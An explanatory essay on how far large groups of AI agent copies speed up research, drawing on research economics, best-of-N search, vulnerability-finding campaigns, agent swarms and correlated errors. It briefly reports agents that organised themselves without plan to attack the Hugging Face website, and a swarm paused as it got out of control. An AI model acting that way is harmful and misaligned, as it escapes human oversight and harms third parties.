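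The Stockfish estimate is much more precise. It implies that doubling the number of tests makes the engine's efficiency improve about 31% faster. But these tests are computer games between versions of the program, so the estimate is for the effect of running more experiments, not adding more people. The developers may also run more tests when they have more promising ideas, which would distort the estimate.

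For each of the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for overall progress, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions they started with. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, as Solomonoff expected of scientists who communicate very well. The ranges are too wide to show whether λ is above 1.

A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite combined many earlier estimates of λ, mostly from whole economies, and found an average of only about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour. Forecasters have had to choose from this wide range. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research. Later sections discuss how such choices affect forecasts and what λ has been for teams of AI agents.

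Estimates based on groups of people may understate how much more a larger group of AI copies would get done. When a field expands, the new recruits may be less productive than the existing researchers, so doubling the headcount may less than double the field's total ability. Identical copies avoid this problem. Trammell adds that they can share their notes and code without years of training. He expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when machines take over research from people, although copies that think alike may duplicate one another's work more often.

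### Ideas are getting harder to find

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. They found the same pattern in every industry and product they examined. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence, most of which agrees.

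The difficulty of finding new ideas is a separate problem from stepping on toes, because it depends on how much people have already found rather than on how many are working at once. A team of constant size would slow down over the decades even if its members never duplicated each other's work.

The figure of 18 may include both effects. If λ is 1, each doubling has become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers do about 4.2 times as much useful research, so each doubling has become only about 4.2 times as hard. The US productivity figures are just as ambiguous. Each time productivity doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of about 13 if λ is 1, but only about 2.8 if λ is 0.4.

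It is also hard to decide whose work to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not add up all the research behind it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. For the US economy as a whole, they measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues report that critics have obtained different results with other reasonable measures, especially for Moore's law. They think the weak statistical link between research effort and US productivity makes this criticism more serious.

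If the figure of 18 is right, copying could supply the extra researchers quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective computing power grows enough in a little over a year to run 18 times as many artificial researchers. The chip industry took more than four decades to expand its research workforce that much. Judging by past experience, though, that increase would only keep chips improving at their old rate. To speed up progress, the number of copies has to grow faster than the problems get harder.

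### Large teams and large fields

The growth models treat all progress as one quantity, but large and small groups may make different kinds of discovery. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared them in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later works cited it:

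disruption = (a − b)/(a + b + c).

Here a is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 suggests that the work replaced what came before it, and a negative score suggests that it developed existing ideas.

Disruption scores fell as teams grew. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the decline, and the same people tended to produce less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams. But the score doesn't measure how valuable a work is. Using a huge detector to confirm a theory may matter more than proposing a new theory, and may require a large team. The results suggest that a million workers might do better in many small teams than in a few large ones, at least when the goal is new ideas.

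A field can become crowded even when its people work in small teams. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers per year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to join it. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal review by an immunologist, describes such fields as ossified and estimates that publications grew about sixteenfold over fifty years in most disciplines.

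Suppose every researcher writes two papers a year and reads 200. In a field of 100 people, everyone can read every paper published that year. In a field of 100,000, each paper is still read 100 times on average, but each researcher reads only a thousandth of the year's output. If people choose papers that others have already cited, most readings go to the same few papers, and a good idea from an unknown author may go unnoticed.

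But citations are an imperfect measure of progress. A mature field might keep citing the same papers because they are right, and fields may grow large after their main ideas are settled. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* notes that it is still unclear how the trend towards larger teams affects the way fields develop.

### The missing geniuses

Bostrom's MegaEarth, with its 700,000 Newtons and Einsteins, suggests that a much larger population would make far more great discoveries. Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, objected that history doesn't support this. Athens in the fourth century BC had Aristotle among perhaps only a few hundred intellectuals. There may now be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, yet we don't have 1,000 Mozarts. Goetz also counted the entries in four lists of important advances in science and technology.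 He found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. He concluded that total progress hardly depends on the number of scientists.

That would make λ roughly zero, but lists of great achievements are poor evidence for it. People tend to pick the most impressive work of each period, so a list may include about as many entries from a slow century as from a productive one. Goetz himself suggested that we call someone an Einstein in every generation without knowing how hard that person's achievement was. Another commenter pointed out that we remember Athens because it had Aristotle. Plenty of other cities with a few hundred intellectuals produced nobody as famous.

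The most common reply was that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A commenter who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described this happening within a few years. In the first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, researchers placed a flake on a surface, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. Later, a publishable result could require two sheets of graphene separated by layers of another material, with every surface perfectly clean and the wires in exact positions. In Jones's model, this is an effect of β. Goetz compared different centuries, so we can't tell from his figures whether scientists were duplicating one another's work or tackling harder problems.

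Goetz preferred an explanation based on limited attention. He argued that research grows with the number of scientists but recognition doesn't, because people in a field can read only so many papers and mostly read authors whom others already cite. He wrote that there might be 10,000 living composers better than Mozart, but we have no way to recognise that many. His critics doubted that organisation was the whole problem. One asked whether science would advance as fast as it does now if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s.

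If discoveries are getting harder, MegaEarth's inhabitants would still make the remaining ones sooner than we will, but many of them would be working on the same problems. Goetz noted that James Watson and Francis Crick were racing other groups to find the structure of DNA, and that anyone with the right tools would have found it within a few months. Another thousand rivals could hardly have brought that discovery forward by years. If attention is the limit instead, most of the 700,000 geniuses would go unread, unless MegaEarth had a much better way of finding good work than citations and fame.

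## Which tasks can be shared among copies with almost no loss?

Copies lose almost nothing to coordination when a job splits into pieces that don't depend on one another. A thousand copies can sort a million documents by topic nearly a thousand times as fast as one copy, so the parallel exponent for this work is close to 1. Copies can also share a search for something rare if it is easy to recognise. But someone still has to check, choose and use what they find, and in two large AI searches in 2026 this was much slower than the searching.

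### What makes a task easy to share

Computer scientists call a job "embarrassingly parallel" if it takes little or no effort to split it into parts that can run at the same time. Computer animation is a common example, since each machine can draw its own frames without seeing anyone else's. To share a job among N copies with almost no loss, we need to be able to answer yes to four questions:

- Can each copy finish its piece without the results of another piece?
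- Can the copies work with little or no communication?
- Are the results easy to combine, for example in a list or a total?
- Are there at least N pieces?

| Task | Independent pieces? | Little communication? | Easy to combine? | Enough pieces for a million copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a million documents by topic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answering customers' questions | Yes | Yes, apart from shared records such as stock levels | Nothing to combine | Only if a million customers are waiting |
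| Testing compounds in a simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ranking the scores | Yes, with a large enough library |
| Writing a history based on a million documents | For the reading, but not the writing | For the reading, but not the writing | No | For the reading, but not the writing |
| Writing one novel | No | No | No | No |

Suppose a document takes one minute to sort. One copy would need almost two years to sort a million documents, a thousand copies would need about 17 hours, and a million copies would need a minute. Two million copies would be no faster unless they split the documents themselves. The job also takes at least as long as its slowest piece, so if a single document takes an hour, adding copies can't bring the total below an hour.

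A task can pass the checklist even if the whole project is hard to share. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 of 15 chosen targets. Testing such designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, no matter how many copies work on the project.

We can make novel-writing fit the checklist by having a million copies write one novel each and keeping the best, but someone then has to find the best one. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 2,800 years of full-time work to read a million novels of 80,000 words.

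### Searching with a checker

This approach works much better when a checker can pick out the right answers. Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. If each attempt takes an hour, one copy would need about six weeks on average, while 5,000 copies would almost certainly have an answer within an hour. If p = 0, perhaps because the solution needs an idea that the model never produces, no number of copies will help. Errors that all the copies share, discussed in a later section, have the same effect.

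While N is well below 1/p, the chance of success is roughly Np, so doubling the number of copies almost doubles it. A better model can replace many copies. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, 500 attempts are as good as 5,000 were before. Models can improve quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

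Finding every flaw in a program takes more attempts than finding a particular one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of finding any particular one. After 5,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance of having found a given flaw, but only about a 50% chance of having found all 100.

When right answers are rare, the checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts with p = 0.001, it would accept about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven would be right. Making ten times as many attempts would leave that proportion the same and give people ten times as many accepted answers to sort through.

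### Why a mixed set of problems takes more attempts

When problems vary in difficulty, the success rate rises more slowly with additional attempts than the formula gives for a single value of p, because a few attempts are enough for the easy problems and the hard ones remain. The table shows a hypothetical set of problems split equally among p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.

| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
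|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 80% |

From ten to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds nearly 20 percentage points to the share of problems solved. After that the gains stop, because almost all the remaining problems are impossible for the model.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in real language models. As the number of attempts grew up to ten-thousandfold, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising, often by about the same amount with each doubling. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. If every problem had given the model the same 15.9% chance, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them, so the problems must have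 varied greatly in difficulty.

In the later tests described above, retries helped with only some of METR's tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained more from retries when they had a checker.

AI models now produce checkable research in bulk. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but someone still has to decide which manuscripts are worth reading.

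### A search through viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes a search of DNA databases that about 950 Claude agents ran for 21 hours with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents found a known type of enzyme next to a repeating DNA pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

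According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the technical report lists 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens in 21.5 hours. That is about 2,800 tokens a second, roughly what thirty copies of Claude Opus 5.5 would write without pausing, so most of the agents can't have been writing throughout. Many sessions may have been short, or the agents may have spent much of the time waiting for their tools.

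Other biologists soon disputed the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had not published this work but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. As of early October, no public evidence had settled the question.

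Accounts also differ on how much people guided the search. Anthropic's announcement says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny quotes a passage from the technical report that gives them a larger role. It says the agents searched "without human intervention" and wrote reports for human reviewers, and then the authors directed further analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

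The agents had no quick way to check what mattered most. They could compare a pattern with published catalogues but not with another team's unpublished notes, and they could not tell from the DNA alone what the system does. The technical report acknowledges that it does not even show that the enzyme is active. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Another 950 agents might find more clusters, but each cluster would add experiments for the human scientists who do all of Anthropic's laboratory work.

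### More software flaws than people can fix

A search for software flaws is easy to divide, and some kinds of flaw are easy to confirm. In an early search, Anthropic's security team focused on memory corruption, in which a program damages data it shouldn't touch. VentureBeat reported that the team chose these flaws because monitoring tools can detect them objectively.

Anthropic later searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read, on a much larger scale. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

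| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review. It reported only 1,862 flaws through the reviewing firms, and it says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because people lack the time to handle them.

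Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". By October 2026, it had reviewed about 6,000 candidates in six months, or 1,000 a month. At that pace, it would need more than two years to review the roughly 28,000 candidates that it had neither reviewed nor reported by November. Using ten times as many agents in the search would only lengthen the queue.

The security company VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict using Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, where it counted 217 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

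Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the two counts of fixes differ. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck's 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Some of the recent reports may still lead to fixes, since patches take time. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them.

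Delay also wastes some of the searching. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to the backlog, because the longer a flaw waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first.

Maintainers also have to spend time on false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data and only one project among many, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had nine left to assess. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

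Companies have the same problem with their own software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders. In it, 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was detecting more flaws than they could fix, and only 11% planned to spend next on more detection.

An organisation that can change the software directly may act much faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports far more fixes in Anthropic's own systems than in other people's projects, though the issues may not be comparable.

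AI can also take over some of the checking and repair. Genewein and colleagues cite a search in which OpenAI's models found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them. Maintainers still have to decide whether to accept such patches, and a patch protects users only once they install it.

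## What have large teams of AI agents achieved?

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work on one task at the same time and share their results. Swarms have rebuilt a database engine from its manual and solved a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. They can finish sooner than a single agent, but they use more tokens. By one estimate, a swarm with ten times as many agents gets only three to five times as much done.

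### How much time does a swarm save?

In the post *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026) summarised in *Import AI 475*, Toby Ord compared two ways to use more computing power on a problem, running a swarm of agents and letting one agent reason for longer. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, so each of the four wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent. Since they all wrote at once, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

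We can use this result to calculate the parallel exponent, λ, for AI agents. Suppose that one agent needs T tokens for a task. If N agents do as much as one agent that writes N^λ times as many tokens as each of them, then

tokens per agent = T/N^λ and total tokens = T × N^(1−λ).

Four agents halved the tokens per agent, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. Ord also estimated that ten times as many agents do as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens, so 10^λ is between 3 and 5, and λ is between 0.48 and 0.70. The table uses the rounded range of 0.5 to 0.7.

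| Agents | Gain in speed | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 2.6 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 10 | 3.2 to 5 times | 2 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 8 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 630 times | 16 to 100 times |

At these rates, a job that costs $10 with one agent would cost between $160 and $1,000 with 10,000 agents. The last row holds only if the exponent stays the same through four tenfold increases in team size. It may well not, since the exponent for people probably falls as groups grow.

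The swarm does worse per token than the single agent. Four agents sharing one agent's token budget do only as well as a single agent with half that budget. Ord therefore sees speed as the main reason to use a swarm.

We also can't infer from the gain in speed how much better a swarm's answers would be if it used the extra work to think harder. For one agent, reasoning 100 to 630 times as long amounts to 6.6 to 9.3 doublings of thinking time. At the average gains per doubling that McFadyen and colleagues measured, this would add roughly 13 to 18 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, but less than a third of a point on HealthBench.

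Ord's range lies within the wide spread of estimates for human researchers. He had hoped to find a lower exponent, because that would have made runaway improvement in AI less likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the returns to swarms to rise as people learn to coordinate agents productively.

A single agent may also do worse on very long tasks than Ord's comparison suggests. A model can only consider a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that writes more than this has to replace its earlier work with a summary. Ord noted in a forum comment that the usual measurements of longer reasoning stop before this point. He guessed that the gains from longer reasoning would slow somewhat beyond it, so adding agents might become competitive. But ten agents that each write 900,000 tokens can't read all of one another's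 reasoning either, so they have to exchange summaries, which may be little better than one agent's summary of its own work.

### Tasks as networks of steps

A single exponent doesn't capture how the steps of a task depend on one another. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network in which each step can start only after the agents have finished the steps it builds on. In a standard swarm, when an agent runs out of steps it can work on, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step.

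Chai scores a swarm by its coverage, which is the share of steps it has finished, and by its best score, which is the highest value among those steps. If a swarm is looking for a good way to train an AI model, coverage is the share of possible recipes it has tried, and the best score is how good its best recipe is.

The simulated tasks imitate this kind of trial and error. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The top layer contains only the starting recipe, and each later step varies a recipe from the layer above, sometimes combining it with others. Deeper steps take longer and are less likely to produce an improvement. Near the top, about five in six variants improve on the recipe they came from, compared with only about one in three in the deepest layer.

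We can work out from these rules how much a swarm could possibly help with a typical task, ignoring the random variation that Chai adds:

1. A step takes 1 unit of time in the top layer and 10 in the deepest, with an even rise in between. A chain of steps through all 17 layers therefore takes about 94 units.
2. Most steps lie in the upper half of the network, so the average step takes about 4.2 units. One agent would need roughly 3,050 units to finish all 723.
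3. No swarm can finish before the longest chain does, so the gain in speed can't exceed 3,050/94, or about 33 times.

In a swarm of 1,000, agents would on average be idle at least 96% of the time on such a task. Under Ord's exponents, somewhere between 150 and 1,100 agents would be enough to reach the 33-fold limit, so the exponents can't hold for 10,000 agents here. The limit would be higher for a task with the same number of steps but fewer layers. Sorting documents has only one layer, so copies can share the work very well.

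A swarm searching only for the best recipe can leave many steps unfinished, but it still has to follow a long chain of them. In the simulations, the best recipe lies 94% of the way down a network of this size, compared with 94% and 92% in the two real searches that Chai used to set the rules. An agent that always chose the right variant to try next could reach such a recipe by following little more than one chain, in about 84 units of time plus any steps needed for combinations. Better choices could therefore speed up one agent's search about as much as using a very large swarm would.

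Both real searches were for ways to train AI models, one for language and one for images. Other kinds of work may have quite different networks, and nobody knows the network of a new research project in advance.

### A browser and a database

Chai's coordinator always knows which steps are available and never gives the same step to two agents. Real swarms have to work out the division of labour as they go. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tested whether a swarm could do this by having one build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the browser as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

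Cursor then tried a task that this swarm had struggled with, rebuilding the database engine SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual but had no access to the original code, the finished program, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded their work on a hidden set of millions of database queries with known answers. It ran its old swarm and a redesigned one with the same models and four-hour limit.

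In the redesigned swarm, planners split the goal into parts, dividing those further where necessary, and give them to workers that write the code. After four hours, its versions of SQLite answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and all of them later reached 100%. The old swarm's scores ranged from 11% to 77%.

The difference between the old and redesigned swarms was greatest with Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old swarm after less than two hours because it was getting out of control. The redesigned swarm reached 80% in four hours.

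| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | Redesigned swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes in about the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Clashes between changes, whole run | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Clashes in the worst-affected file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm looked about 70 times as productive, but much of its activity was agents undoing or duplicating one another's work. Its code included three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, because planners who didn't know about each other had designed the same component. During the run, 1,173 agents edited the same file. When two changes clashed, a worker usually overwrote the other agent's change or gave up its own.

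Cursor's remedies resemble the rules of a well-run company. Planners must ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question, and they record their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolves conflicting changes. Workers can flag a file that has grown too large, and another agent splits it while the system blocks further edits. Agents can make a necessary change to central code even if it breaks other parts, provided they leave a comment explaining it.

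The redesign also produced much shorter programs. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper model Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm wrote 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one wrote 9,908.

Since the models and the time limit were the same, better organisation must explain most of the improvement. The parallel exponent for agents therefore depends on how they divide the work as well as on the task. Newer models don't necessarily cooperate better. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running it fell into runaway loops unlike any seen with the other models. Lin thought the model was more sensitive to the exact wording of instructions, and Cursor had no time to adapt them, so it used the older GPT-5.5.

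Runs cost from $1,339 to $10,565. When GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work, the workers alone cost $9,373. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 carried out the plans, the workers cost $411. A collective can therefore consist of a few strong planners and many weaker workers, at least when a manual settles most of the difficult questions beforehand.

Lin suspects that the swarm's main advantage is better use of the context window rather than parallel work. A lone agent has to keep the whole project in context while it works on the details, whereas a planner never sees the details and a worker needs only the context for its own piece. If this is right, a swarm could do better than one agent on a long project even when speed doesn't matter. But the experiment compared swarms with other swarms. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, graded those runs only informally, and drew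 no conclusions about their quality. We can't calculate λ from these results.

Rebuilding SQLite is also easier than designing a new database. The manual describes in detail what the program should do, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public code during training.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with a quantity such as its speed growing without limit in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

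In September 2026, OpenAI proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains the proof and a version of it in the proof-checking language Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

That amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 even for a swarm this large, one agent could have done as much in one to six years. This assumes that all the agents worked on the problem throughout, which they didn't. According to *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), OpenAI first gave groups of agents different problems, then moved the effort to Navier–Stokes as they made progress.

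Apart from that change of direction, people did little to coordinate the work. Within each group, the agents exchanged ideas on their own, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed the best ideas between groups. The agents sent about 2.7 million messages, or three per agent per hour. An agent reading every message would have had to read more than eight a second, so any useful arrangement had to keep most messages from most agents.

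We can't tell from the result how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI used an internal model, and nobody has reported what one copy of it could do in a few months. A single agent might have found the proof more slowly, or become stuck on a wrong approach.

The origin of some of the ideas is also disputed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers from New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of exploiting leaked details of research. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex. The dispute doesn't affect the proof's validity, but if the agents began with a person's good idea, the run is weaker evidence that a swarm can find such ideas by itself.

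Results of this kind don't require a company-run swarm. Mollick (2026) recounts in *The Organizational AI Gap* that in November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. One person can direct many agents, so this doesn't mean that a single agent was enough.

### Do more agents make a swarm more intelligent?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that swarms are useful mainly for speed, and that adding agents does much less for intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviewed, the gains on harder problems often shrank very quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. He finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough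 in how agents divide problems. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like.

Naam contrasts these experiments with forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which assume far larger gains from extra agents. In his charts, one unit on each curve is the gain from using ten agents instead of one. The gain from adding more agents depends heavily on what is measured. If a test score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents, a billion agents gain nine units. If we instead measure work done and λ is 0.5, they gain about 14,600 units.

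Ord's figures and Naam's don't contradict each other, and both writers consider speed the main benefit. The same swarm's useful work could grow with the square root of its size while its test score rises by a few points for each tenfold increase, because extra thinking itself brings diminishing returns. As in Hutter's chess example, the size of the gain depends on the scale used to measure it. A forecast goes wrong if it treats growth in useful work as growth in the difficulty of the problems the swarm can solve.

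Results from one commercial product are consistent with this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line computer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% as a single agent and 91.9% in "ultra" mode, where it directs other agents. The software company Tosea, which copied these figures from OpenAI's announcement, warned that the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The 3.1-point gain looks small partly because the single agent left little room for improvement. The failure rate fell by more than a quarter, from 11.2% to 8.1%. Some of the gain may come from using more tokens, which could have helped a single agent too.

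Naam also points out that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weaker evidence about swarms. AI experiments need a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips could explain the small increase even if the agents worked together well. The number of experiments also doesn't measure how useful they were.

The Navier–Stokes proof is the best evidence against a strong version of Naam's view, because the swarm solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics. His claim is about repeated breakthroughs, though, and nobody knows whether one agent could have managed this one given enough time. The distinction between speed and intelligence also matters less in practice. If a proof takes a swarm four days and would take a single agent six years, few people would wait for the single agent. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay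 on his blog, doubted that the limits of swarms would matter much while the underlying models kept improving so quickly.

Ethan Mollick, who studies and teaches management, is more impressed by how swarms organise themselves. He had expected that people would need to design their agents' organisation as carefully as they build a company, but he wrote in *The Dot and the Swarm* that OpenAI's run had changed his mind. He saw the same thing on a small scale when he asked Codex for ideas for a blog post and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen. He also mentions an incident in which agents organised to attack the website Hugging Face, forming teams and communicating in ways that nobody had planned.

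Agents can organise themselves inefficiently and still get results. With Ord's exponents, a swarm of 10,000 would lose at least 93% of its effort to duplicated work, communication and other overhead, but it could still solve a famous problem. Cursor's old swarm also divided up its own work, but it produced more clashes than changes until engineers redesigned the rules. A company that pays for its tokens may therefore still benefit from designing the organisation carefully.

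Self-organisation also works best when all the agents serve one goal. Two months after his post on swarms, Mollick described companies where teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times as productive with AI, but the companies as a whole struggled to benefit. The teams' projects caused conflicts with the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. He wrote that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI simply has 10,000 private accounts.

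## Is a group of copies as good as a group of different people?

Copies of one AI model can coordinate more easily than people, but they tend to make the same mistakes. On questions of judgement that nobody can check quickly, a thousand copies may be worth only a few independent opinions. Copies do better when the work can be split into separate parts or when a checker can catch their errors.

### Why groups can beat their members

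Groups can beat their members because errors partly cancel. Suppose that an object weighs 100 kilograms and two people guess 90 and 108. Their average, 99, is closer than either guess. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

In this example, 1 = 82 − 81. If both people had guessed 90, the variance would be zero and averaging would not help.

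Members also know different things, whereas a second copy of a model adds no knowledge unless it has seen something the first has not.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority vote is to be right on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that each member of the group has the same chance p of being right and that the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above ½, larger groups are more likely to choose the right answer, and their chance of being right approaches 1 as they grow. At p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. If p is below ½, larger groups do worse.

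### How shared errors shrink a group

Copies of one model don't satisfy Condorcet's independence condition. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the voters always fail together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on combining several lines of reasoning, derives the effect from the variance of the share of n voters who are right:

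variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The correlated group's vote is therefore as variable as that of a smaller independent group, with

effective number of voters = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 10 voters count as | 1,000 voters count as | A million voters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
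| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of voters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many we add. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is approximate when some voters err more often than others.

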